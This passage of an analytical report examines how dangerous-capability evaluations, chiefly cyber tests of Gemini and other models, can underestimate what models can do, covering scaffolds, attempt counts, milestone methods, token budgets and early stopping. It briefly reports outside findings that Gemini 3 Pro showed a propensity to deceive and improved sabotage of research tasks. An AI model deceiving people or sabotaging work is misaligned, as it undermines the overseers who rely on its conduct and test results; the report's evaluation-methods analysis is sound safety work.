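| Final agent | GPT-4o throughout | 5 | 79 |
| Final agent | GPT-4o, with o1-preview writing the plan | 5 | 81 |

The model was GPT-4o throughout, so the rise from 26 tasks solved to 79 is a true elicitation gap of at least 53 tasks, or 62 percentage points. Giving the original loop ten attempts accounts for 17 of the 53. The other 36 came from the better tools, the prompts and the longer turn limit, even though the final agent had only five attempts.

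Switching models mattered less. In the original loop, replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, raised the number of tasks solved by 23. In the final agent, using o1-preview for planning raised it by only two, though only six tasks remained unsolved by then.

The original loop may also have ranked the models in the wrong order. GPT-4o scored well below the older GPT-4, both with one attempt and with ten. Palisade didn't report a score for GPT-4 with the final agent, so GPT-4 might have stayed ahead. But GPT-4o tripled its score once it had suitable tools and prompts, which suggests that its low original score was due more to the loop than to the model. A developer that uses one weak set-up for every model could misjudge which model needs the closest attention.

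### Which parts of the agent mattered

Palisade then ran an ablation study, in which researchers remove one component at a time to see how much the score falls. Starting from the 81 solved by the best agent, it got these results:

- 73 without structured output
- 77 with 10 turns instead of 30
- 78 without the planning step
- 78 without the extra software
- 78 with commands cut off after 10 seconds instead of five minutes

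Removing structured output, which mostly prevents formatting mistakes, caused the biggest loss, but no single component explains the gain. Google DeepMind later let Gemini 3 Pro correct malformed tool calls, which guards against the same kind of failure. Losses of three or four tasks are less certain, because Palisade found that an agent could solve a task on one try and fail it on the next with identical settings.

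The ablation also understates how much each component adds to a weak set-up. The agent had five attempts in every run, and a component that doubles the chance of success on each attempt changes little if the agent would have succeeded in one of the five anyway. Components can also substitute for each other. For example, a model without a plan can work out its approach in its written thoughts.

Tree of Thoughts, a more elaborate method, did no better than the simpler agent. The method had the agent propose five possible actions at each point, try each one and keep the two most promising lines of work. Palisade found that repeated attempts with ReAct worked better. For tasks this easy, most of the gain came from ordinary engineering, which a moderately skilled attacker could also do.

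### Two reasons to discount the Palisade result

Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Palisade became suspicious when an agent based on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo got stuck and submitted flags from unrelated tasks. The team then asked the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. Seven of these took only a turn or two. Palisade attributes this to the tasks being easy, but couldn't rule out memorisation.

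Memorised flags can't explain most of the gap. Even if all nine were memorised and counted only towards the later score, GPT-4o would still have risen from 26 to 70. Memorisation matters more in the comparison with Google DeepMind, because Turtayev and colleagues suggest it may explain why GPT models started from a higher score than Gemini.

The second reason is that Palisade improved its agent over several weeks on the same tasks it used for the final score. Some changes, such as installing the exact programs the model had requested, may have suited those 85 tasks better than new ones. This makes the final score a less reliable forecast for other hacking challenges. But attackers also adapt their tools to the target, so this kind of tuning is fairly realistic in a misuse test.

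Google DeepMind's researchers saw signs that Gemini 1.0 could do more than their tests showed. The model often had the correct action among its candidates but didn't rank it first, and extra attempts can fix that kind of failure. How much more it could have done is unknown, because nobody has published a run of Gemini 1.0 in Palisade's agent, and the gain for GPT-4o may not carry over to a weaker model.

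The benchmark is now too easy for frontier models, but researchers still use it for much smaller ones. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026), for example, uses it to test models that can run on local machines.

### Naptime: the same models with a debugger

Project Zero, Google's security research team, had been building its own hacking agent, Naptime, since mid-2023. In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024) published results for four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

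They used two sets of tests from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark by Meta. In the buffer-overflow tests, the model has to make a program write too much data into a fixed block of memory, so that it prints a score that normal use can't produce. In the "advanced memory corruption" tests, the model has to find an input that crashes the program.

Meta had shown each model the program's whole source file and asked for a single string as the answer. The model couldn't run the program, and it wasn't allowed to write out any reasoning. Meta concluded from the low scores that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

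Naptime let the models work more like a human researcher. It gave them four tools:

- A code browser showed the source of any function and where the program used it.
- A Python tool ran scripts, for example to calculate an exact sequence of bytes.
- A debugger ran the program on a chosen input, paused it and showed the contents of its memory.
- A reporter let the model declare success, which triggered an automatic check, or give up.

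Each attempt could last up to 16 steps, and the automatic check identified which of several attempts had worked.

Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's original prompt with one, 10 and 20 attempts, so their results separate the effect of the tools from the effect of extra attempts. The table gives the average scores with 20 attempts in both set-ups. A score of 1 means the model passed every test, and some tests give partial credit.

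| Model | Buffer overflow, original prompt | Buffer overflow, Naptime | Memory corruption, original prompt | Memory corruption, Naptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro went from almost no credit on the buffer-overflow tests to almost full marks, with the same number of attempts. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly improved. Glazunov and Brand think a model needs a certain level of ability before it can benefit from a complex set of tools, because it has to request the source code, write a working script, run the program and report the result without a serious mistake. This is the main reason not to assume that Gemini 1.0 would have gained as much from Palisade's agent as GPT-4o did. It also means that a developer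 can't measure the elicitation gap once and apply the figure to later models, since a more capable model may have a larger gap in the same tests.

### Why the best-known Naptime figures mislead

In their summary, Glazunov and Brand report that scores rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows and from 0.24 to 0.76 on memory corruption. The buffer-overflow comparison is between a single attempt in Meta's test and at least ten in Naptime. With one attempt in each, GPT-4 Turbo's score still rose from 0.02 to 0.71.

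The second figure compares two different models. GPT-4 Turbo scored the 0.76, but it had scored only 0.16 in Meta's paper, so the 0.24 must come from another model. The test had changed too. Glazunov and Brand added AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors reliably, and with one attempt this alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the original prompt from 0.16 to 0.32. They also found that many of the programs contained an unintended, easy way to cause a crash. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The table uses the repaired tests, with AddressSanitizer in both set-ups, so the fair comparison is from 0.32 to 0.55.

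On those repaired tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower with Naptime than with the original prompt when given a single attempt (0.22 against 0.27). With more attempts, its score levelled off at 0.32 with the original prompt, but with Naptime it reached 0.51 after 10 attempts and 0.58 after 20. A tester who tried the tools with one attempt, and then 20 attempts without the tools, could easily have concluded that the elicitation gap was small, because the large gain came only from combining the two.

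Changing the prompt also had a large effect. Meta's prompt for the buffer-overflow tests didn't mention that the program had a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit one, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. The added sentence makes the task a little easier, because real software isn't guaranteed to have a flaw, but an attacker can use the same sentence whether or not it is true.

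Glazunov and Brand still thought that such tools had to improve substantially before they would matter in the team's daily work. Every test program has a flaw that the model can always reach through the command line, but in a large system, much of the work is deciding where to look.

### Big Sleep's flaw in SQLite

Project Zero's next agent, Big Sleep, was built around Gemini 1.5 Pro and found a previously unknown memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine (Willison, 2024, *From Naptime to Big Sleep*). SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. The team had concentrated on variants of known flaws, since attackers often exploit flaws similar to ones already patched.

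This success shows that Gemini 1.5 Pro could do this kind of work with the right tools. It doesn't measure an elicitation gap, because the team published no matching search of SQLite by the same model with a plain prompt. In *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, Hasnain quotes the team's view that its results were highly experimental and that a fuzzer built for the target would probably have been at least as effective. A fuzzer is a program that feeds large numbers of generated inputs to software until something breaks.

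Naptime and Big Sleep were Google security research projects and weren't part of the formal risk tests. Google DeepMind's later cyber tests share several of their features, including written planning, Python and many attempts. The tools listed for Gemini 3 Pro don't include a separate debugger or code browser, although a model with a command line can run a debugger if the testers have installed one. Google DeepMind hasn't published a run of Big Sleep on its key skills benchmark, which would be a natural check on whether the agent used in its tests was strong enough.

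The two efforts have since come closer together, at least for products. By July 2026, the Big Sleep team was writing tests for 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialised model. That month, Google DeepMind also tried the model on the system that scans new code for Chrome. The flaws in that test had never been public, so the model can't have memorised them.

### METR's measurements of Gemini

METR has tested both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work by a human expert, that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR added Gemini 3 Pro on 3 February 2026 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 15 April, each roughly two months after the model's release, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

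METR first elicits each model's capabilities on a small development set, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set, for about 1,000 runs in all. Separating the sets avoids the weakness in Palisade's method, because METR can't fit the scaffold to the tasks it scores. Finally, METR checks the runs for cheating and for token budgets that were too small. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

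METR's figures can't show whether Google DeepMind tried hard enough to draw out Gemini's abilities, because the two teams score success differently. METR's time horizon depends on how often the model succeeds across the six runs, whereas Google DeepMind's cyber tests count a challenge as solved if at least one of many attempts succeeds. Google DeepMind's RE-Bench score mostly uses the best of 16 runs and compares it with a human solution. A model that rarely succeeds would look weak in METR's test and strong in Google DeepMind's cyber tests, even if neither team made a mistake.

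METR and Google DeepMind could compare results directly on RE-Bench, because METR draws some of its own tasks from that benchmark and Google DeepMind used METR's Modular scaffold with few changes. METR now picks a scaffold to suit each model. If it ran Gemini 3 Pro on the same five RE-Bench tasks with its preferred scaffold and the same 32 hours, the difference between the two scores would measure part of the gap between what Google DeepMind's test showed and what the model can do.

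METR's test also has an upper limit. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested Google DeepMind's most capable models since November 2023, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). This work has produced little that outsiders can compare with the company's own scores. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from more than 30 models and isn't meant to compare individual models or developers.

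AISI also warns that it may generally underestimate what models can do. Some of that underestimation is deliberate. In its work on cyber trends, AISI gives every model a simple scaffold and a fixed token limit so that it can compare models over time. It acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that both choices lower the scores. These choices are sensible for measuring a trend, but they make the results a poor check on whether a developer tried hard enough.

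The Trends Report gives a sense of how much a better scaffold can add. On SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering, AISI compared the strongest model in a basic scaffold with the strongest agent anyone had built by the same date. The difference was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The best agent and the best basic set-up may have used different models, so this comparison isolates the scaffold's effect less well than Palisade's or Project Zero's. More recently, AISI saw signs that the gap was narrowing, but it couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the benchmark too easy.

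AISI's hardest published cyber test doesn't yet cover Gemini. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network on which AISI tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards switched off. AISI expects to test other companies' models in future.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, agreed in May 2026 to evaluate Google DeepMind's models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces the same arrangement with Microsoft and xAI. The agreement doesn't include a test score to compare with Google DeepMind's own.

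### Who tested Gemini for Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind also brings in outside groups to test its models, and for a time it didn't name them. In April 2025 Fortune asked whether Google had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to evaluators from the US or UK government, and Google didn't answer. Later that month it added a mention of "third party external testers" to the model card. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, notes in its *Open Letter Background Information* that the reports Google published over the next two months didn't name the testers either.

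By December 2025 the company was more open about its outside testers. Isaac and Larter named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the experts who had tested its models, including Gemini 3. They didn't say which group had tested which ability, or for how long.

Google DeepMind summarises outside groups' findings on Gemini 3 Pro in its November 2025 report. The groups designed their own tests and worked with a similar, earlier version of the model.

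| Area | Outside test | Outside finding | Google DeepMind's own finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | Experts play out attack scenarios | Saves time for trained users; little or negative value for less trained ones | Minimal help, mostly time savings |
| Radiological and nuclear | A series of evaluations | "Moderate" potential for misuse, but answers too incomplete to help significantly | Minimal help; nuclear answers accurate and actionable but not new |
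| Cyber | Realistic attack scenarios | Faster than people on some tasks; weaker on hard ones | 11/12 hard v1 challenges; 0/13 on v2 |
| Manipulation | About 75,000 prompts on topics such as extremism | Low rate of overtly harmful answers | No significant gain in persuasive effect over 2.5 Pro |
| AI research | Attempts to sabotage research | Better at sabotage than earlier Gemini models, but unreliable on complex tasks | RE-Bench score below the alert threshold |
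| Deception | Situations in which deceiving people pays off | "Substantial propensity" to deceive in limited circumstances | 1/4 stealth and 3/11 situational-awareness challenges |

Google DeepMind judged the outside results consistent with its own for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for cyber and for AI research. It called the outside results on manipulation a useful complement. It also concluded that the outside tests had confirmed that its approach to assessing risk was effective.

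The table supports a weaker conclusion, because in three of the six areas the outside testers measured something different from what Google DeepMind measured. A count of harmful answers doesn't show how persuasive a model is, and a test of sabotage doesn't show how quickly it can do research. The deception testers found a tendency that Google DeepMind's stealth and situational-awareness tests weren't built to detect. Google DeepMind accepted that this tendency could affect users in rare cases but thought severe harm very unlikely, because the model was still poor at stealth and situational awareness. That argument relies on Google DeepMind's own low scores, which could understate the model's abilities if the elicitation was weak.

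On radiological and nuclear risks, the outside testers placed the model on the second of four levels, which run from minimal to catastrophic. Google DeepMind's experts found that the model gave minimal help. The two scales may differ enough for both findings to be right, but outside readers can't check whether they do. Where the two sides measured similar things, none of the outside findings was clearly higher or lower than Google DeepMind's.

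### What agreement shows when both sides are constrained

The outside cyber results agree with those of Google DeepMind, which is good evidence against some mistakes, such as a bug in Google DeepMind's controller. If such a bug were the only reason Gemini 3 Pro failed on hard cyber tasks, a team with different software would probably have found the model much stronger.

Agreement between outside testers and Google DeepMind is weaker evidence about abilities that both teams could have missed. Its strength depends on how likely the outside testers were to find those abilities if they existed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Google DeepMind's cyber tests left a large elicitation gap, and that outside testers would agree with the company 95% of the time if the gap were small. If the gap were large, testers with a basic scaffold and a week to work would still agree 80% of the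 time, because they would miss the same abilities. Their agreement should therefore lower the estimate only from 50% to about 46%. If testers with better tools and several months would agree only 20% of the time when the gap is large, their agreement should lower it to about 17%.

These percentages are invented, but a reader can't tell which case is closer to the truth without details of the outside cyber testers' time, tools and attempts. The right place for those details is the section on independent testing in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), directly after the section on elicitation.

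If a developer sees an outside group's test questions, those questions can end up in a later model's training data and spoil the test. To address this, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot in August 2026 with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and three other organisations to test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks inside an encrypted environment. This should make high scores easier to trust, but it may not help with low ones, since both Palisade and METR relied on finding and fixing spurious failures, which is harder when each side's view of the test is restricted.

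An outside check on elicitation would need to keep both the task and the model fixed. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind could have given a team like Project Zero the 13 v2 challenges, the model and enough time to build its own agent. If that team had also solved none of the challenges, Google DeepMind's score of zero would have been much more convincing.

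## Attempts, steps and computing time

A model with good tools can still fail a challenge it is able to solve. Language models generate text partly at random, so two attempts with identical settings can go differently, and a promising attempt can run out of steps before it finishes. How much these failures lower the score depends on how many attempts the model gets, how many steps each attempt allows and how much computing power it can use.

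### How easily testers miss a rare success

If a model solves a challenge with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails all N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. It therefore succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

When all N attempts fail, testers want to know how large p could still be. The usual answer is the 95% upper bound, which is the largest p that would produce N straight failures at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N.

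| Attempts, N | Chance of seeing at least one success if p = 1% | 95% upper bound on p after zero successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 75 | 53% | 3.9% |
| 200 | 87% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 0.3% |

Google DeepMind has allowed its models between 10 and 200 attempts in its cyber tests, so its chance of noticing an ability that succeeds in only 1% of attempts has varied widely from model to model.

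A model with a 3.9% success rate, the upper bound, would have a 95% chance of solving the challenge at least once in 75 attempts. Zero successes therefore can't rule out success by an attacker who tries as many times as the testers did. For an attacker who gets only two attempts, the same result limits the chance of success to about 8%. To show at this level of confidence that an attacker's chance is below 10%, testers need about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker will make. They can manage this for an intruder whose first mistake sets off an alarm. It is much harder for someone searching a downloaded program for flaws, who can try thousands of times without anyone noticing.

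The formula applies to one challenge at a time and can mislead testers who use an average success rate across challenges. If half the challenges in a set are impossible for a model and it solves the other half 2% of the time, its average success rate is 1%. With 200 attempts at each challenge, the formula would predict that the model solves 87% of the set, but the model would solve about 49%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) examines how to forecast success over up to 10,000 attempts from 1 to 100 attempts per problem, and checks the forecasts against 10,000 withheld attempts. Such methods have almost nothing to extrapolate from if a model has failed every attempt at every challenge.

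Success rates and counts of solved challenges also measure different things. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once and had an average success rate of 59% on a different suite of full attacks.

### Attacks with several stages

If an attack has four stages and the model has a 30% chance of completing each, its chance of completing the whole attack is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. A tester who makes 75 attempts has a 54% chance of never seeing the model complete the attack.

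The number of attempts affects how to read Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero on the 13 multi-stage v2 challenges. If each attempt at any of the challenges had a 0.8% chance of success and Google DeepMind made 75 attempts at each, the model would score zero only about once in 2,800 times. A zero would then be strong evidence that the model didn't have that chance on every challenge. With ten attempts at each, the same model would score zero 35% of the time. Without the number of attempts on v2, a reader can't tell how strong the evidence is. Even with 75 attempts at each, a model with a 0.8% chance on only one challenge, and none on the rest, would score zero more than half the time.

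The end-to-end rate is also calculated as if every failure sent the attacker back to the beginning. If it did, an attacker using the model in this example would need about 175 tries at individual stages, on average, to finish the attack. An attacker who keeps a foothold in the network after a failed stage would need only about 13 (4 ÷ 0.3). So a model with an end-to-end rate of 0.8% might be of little use against a target that forces attackers to start over, but very useful against one that doesn't.

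### Credit for stages

Phuong and colleagues tried to get around this problem when they tested Gemini 1.0 in 2024. In their milestone method, testers divide a task into stages and start the model at the beginning of each one, as if it had already completed the earlier ones. They then estimate the success rate for each stage and multiply the rates.

The method gets a lot of information out of a few runs. On a four-stage task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten runs at every stage. From those 40 failures per model, the researchers calculated with 97.5% credibility that the chance of completing the whole task in one run was less than 1 in 2,700. Forty failures at the whole task would have shown only that the chance was below about 9%.

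Multiplying the rates is valid only if the model has to pass through the chosen stages in the chosen order. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the method on ten tasks, mostly from a public benchmark of multi-step problems. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 times on each whole task and 100 times on each stage. When they counted a run as successful only if the model completed every stage in order, only one of the ten true success rates fell outside the estimated range. When they counted any run that reached the right final answer, seven fell outside, and the estimates were consistently too low because the models had found routes that the stages didn't include.

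The chosen tasks were highly sequential, which should have favoured the method. In real intrusions, attackers usually have more alternatives, such as a different vulnerable machine or a stolen password that makes an exploit unnecessary, so the underestimate could well be larger.

The method can also go wrong if success at every stage depends on the same thing. Suppose a model recognises a certain kind of flaw in 30% of its runs, and completes all four stages in those runs and none in the others. Separate tests would show a 30% success rate at each stage, and multiplying would give 0.8%, but the true rate is 30%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-stage version of this example to show why its bounds require the model's chance of passing a stage to stay below the tested rate, whatever happened earlier in the run. The paper notes that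 tests from prepared starting points can't check this.

They also reanalysed the "Implement paper" record to find how many stage tries an attacker could make while the chance of completing the task stayed at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. Assuming their condition holds, the limit is 185 tries if every failure erases all progress, but only 10 if the attacker keeps each completed stage.

### Expert best-of-N

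Phuong and colleagues used another method, expert best-of-N, for stages that the model never completed. At each step, the model proposes N possible next actions, and the testers sort them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that would make progress.

The model receives more help the further down the list the expert has to go. Choosing the action in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which is equivalent to multiplying the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). This factor is 1/2 for the top action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. If the expert picks the top action at two steps and the second action at a third step, the estimated success rate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/6, or about 4%.

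The weakness is the factor of 1/2, which halves the estimated success rate at every step, even when the model would have chosen correctly without help. On a task with 20 steps that the model always gets right, the method would give a success rate of about one in a million. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates had little connection with the true rates and were too low on every task. The method also takes a lot of expert time, because somebody has to read several proposals at each step.

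Expert best-of-N can still show whether a model can produce the right action at all, and where it gets stuck. That would be useful for Google DeepMind's v2 challenges, provided nobody treated the result as a probability. Both methods tend to give estimates that are too low, which is more dangerous in a safety test than estimates that are too high.

### What repeated attempts share

Restarting a model in a clean environment makes each attempt independent, but all the attempts still share the same prompt, tools and target. If the prompt misleads the model, or the test machine lacks a program that the attack needs, p may be close to zero whether the model gets 75 attempts or 75,000. The upper bound of 3.9% then applies only to that set-up. An attacker with a better prompt might succeed 20% of the time.

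Testers can guard against this by spreading their attempts across several prompts. Suppose there are five plausible prompts, and the model succeeds 20% of the time with one of them and never with the others. Testers who pick one prompt and use it for 75 attempts have a one in five chance of picking the one that works. If they make 15 attempts with each prompt, they have a 96% chance of seeing a success. Google DeepMind doesn't mention varying its prompts or scaffold between attempts at the same cyber challenge.

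The step limit is another thing that every attempt shares. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 200 attempts of up to 40 steps add up to 8,000 steps per challenge, but no single attempt could carry out an attack that needs 41. (Forty may be enough for many of the single-skill challenges.)

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with ten short attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens. The team, based mostly at AISI, ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The table shows the average success rates at the largest token budget, and the total budget at which ten short attempts began to do better than one long one.

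| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long attempt | At least one of ten short attempts | Ten short attempts do better from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 10 million | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 42% | 61% | About 219,000 |
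| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million | 50% | 78% | About 23,000 |

On the question-and-answer tests, fresh attempts helped early and by a lot. On the three benchmarks where the model works with tools over many turns, splitting the budget into separate attempts helped only near the maximum, and only slightly. The newest models tended to gain least from splitting, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse. Hacking challenges resemble these three benchmarks more than they resemble the medical questions, so many short attempts are probably a poor substitute for longer ones, especially for new models.

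### Larger budgets in cyber tests

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published results from their private cyber tasks, run with much larger budgets than evaluators normally use. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can't process that much text at once, so AISI used compaction, in which software condenses the earlier part of the record to make room for new work. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Until about November 2025, extra budget had mostly added cost, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes.

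McFadyen and colleagues added results for more models and checked whether success rates levelled off as models used more tokens. They counted a success rate as level if, at the end of the tested range, it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Models attempted each task five times, and the software notified them when they succeeded.

| Cyber test | Models | Largest budget per attempt | Effect of the larger budget | Plateau |
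|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's capture-the-flag suite | Ten, from OpenAI's o3 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | 50 million tokens | About 8% of tasks solved only with more than 10 million tokens | None of the ten models |
| The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Five, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million tokens | No model finished with less than 30 million tokens | Sonnet 4.5 at a low level, Mythos Preview at a high one |
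| Irregular's private tasks | Older and newer frontier models | 1,000 turns | Continued gains for newer models, smaller gains for older ones | No figure published |

On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A test with a small budget therefore shows a modest score that would keep rising slowly with more tokens, with no sudden jump to give the testers a reason to continue.

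The token budget can greatly affect headline figures. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. For the best current models, the estimate is roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI also found that the number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in line with the time it takes a skilled person. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, such as a serious attack on a company.

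The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI reported in May 2026 that a later version of Mythos Preview, with up to 100 million tokens, finished it in six of ten attempts and finished another range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. If AISI had made only three attempts at Cooling Tower, a model with a 30% success rate would have had a 34% chance of failing all of them, leaving the range unsolved.

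AISI also counts how many of the 32 steps a model completes. This count doesn't require multiplying, as the milestone method does, and it distinguishes a model that nearly finished from one that never started. But it isn't a probability of success, because the steps differ in difficulty and the last few may be the hardest.

These results come from ranges with no active defenders, where the model starts with access to the network. None of the models in the published comparison came from Google DeepMind. Larger budgets don't help on every test. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget on SWE-Bench Pro from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points, and that every model's score on HealthBench levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether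 it succeeds.

### The Deep Think result

Extra computing time did not seem to help in Google DeepMind's cyber tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Deep Think mode did worse than the ordinary mode after adjusting for inference costs, and showed no greater ability even at high levels of inference.

The two findings can both be right, because the extra computing went to different things. Deep Think uses it on each answer, whereas AISI's larger budgets let a model take more actions, see what happened and change course. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment, the limit on reasoning for each call stayed at 16,000 tokens while the total budget grew into the millions. A hacker may learn which ports are open on the target by typing another command, but not by thinking longer before typing one. The Deep Think result is therefore evidence that longer thinking adds little on these challenges, but it doesn't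 show what 3.1 Pro would have done with more steps, or with 50 million tokens per attempt.

Adjusting for cost makes sense because Google DeepMind uses these tests to judge how much cheaper a major attack would become. A mode that solves the same challenges at ten times the price doesn't reduce an attacker's costs any further, nor does it raise them, since the attacker can leave Deep Think switched off. The adjusted result helps to show which mode is better value, but it has no bearing on whether the model is below the CCL. Google DeepMind has to judge that from the score of the higher-scoring mode.

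The adjusted score is the wrong measure for a well-funded attacker, such as a state agency or a large ransomware group. Such an attacker needs to know whether the model can do the job at all, and the price of tokens is unlikely to deter it. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. A model that completed an attack only 0.8% of the time would cost about $1,200 per success at the average price, or $7,400 at the highest. In a test with 75 attempts, that model would probably fail every one.

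AISI reports that one frontier model found a chain of five steps that let an ordinary user of a misconfigured system reach other users' work and data. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

For rich attackers, the Deep Think finding that matters is that more inference didn't reveal higher capability, even before adjusting for cost. A graph of success against tokens for both modes, without a cost adjustment, would show how much extra inference helps both rich and poor attackers.

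### When to stop testing

At $10 a run, 75 attempts at each of the 13 v2 challenges would cost about $10,000. Lowering the upper bound on each challenge to 0.8% would take about 370 attempts per challenge and cost about $48,000 in total. The real cost may be several times higher, because v2 challenges could use more tokens than AISI's tasks, but it would still be a small expense for Google. Smaller evaluators, and companies that test many versions of a model, have more reason to save money.

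Testers can choose the budget per attempt by plotting cost per success against budget. Very small budgets produce few successes, so the cost of each is high. That cost falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their harder tasks and suggest using the budget with the lowest cost per success to avoid overspending. An economical attacker would choose the same budget. The success rate may still rise with larger budgets, so testers concerned about a state attacker should test those too.

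AISI's testing framework, Inspect, also lets evaluators automatically skip a task's remaining repeats after consistent results, according to AISI's *Early Stopping*. If a challenge counts as solved after one success, stopping at that success can't change the verdict, although it discards information about the success rate. But stopping after a series of failures increases the chance of missing a rare ability.

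AISI's more elaborate tool, optstop, keeps a running estimate of the model's success rate and a credible interval, the range in which the true rate probably lies. It ends testing when the interval is narrower than a chosen width or has almost stopped shrinking. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested it in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten repeats. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed no score by more than about two percentage points.

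A long series of failures also produces a narrow interval, so a tool like this could stop just when testers should keep trying. To prevent this, Optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is when the estimated success rate is below 1%. In a simplified calculation for a single task, with no prior assumption about p, the standard rule at a width of five percentage points would stop after about 80 straight failures, and the stricter rule after about 415. A model with a success rate of 0.8% would have a 52% chance of failing about 80 times in a row, but only a 3% chance of failing about 415 times in a row.

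The main experiment didn't test this safeguard, because even its weakest model scored about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately. None of the nine settings involved a model working for hours on an attack, so the savings may not carry over to dangerous-capability tests.

Optstop also fits poorly with Google DeepMind's one-success rule, which requires enough attempts at each challenge separately. The tool can stop testing a whole group of tasks once it has a precise estimate of their average success rate. If a model solves one of 13 attacks 5% of the time and never solves the others, its average is about 0.4%, and a precise estimate of that average would look reassuring. Evaluators could safely try optstop in what AISI's *Optimal stopping* calls shadow mode, in which the full test runs as planned and the tool only records when it would have stopped.

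Testers should fix their rule for choosing the number of runs before they see any results. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that their guarantees don't hold as stated if testers choose the number after seeing the results.

### Falling prices

A token budget that is generous at a model's release becomes less so as computing gets cheaper. AISI expects falling token prices to put larger budgets within reach of more people. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase takes between four and five doublings, so each doubling adds about five percentage points on average. If token prices halved every year, the success rate of an attacker who always spent the same amount would rise by about five points a year, even with an unchanged model.

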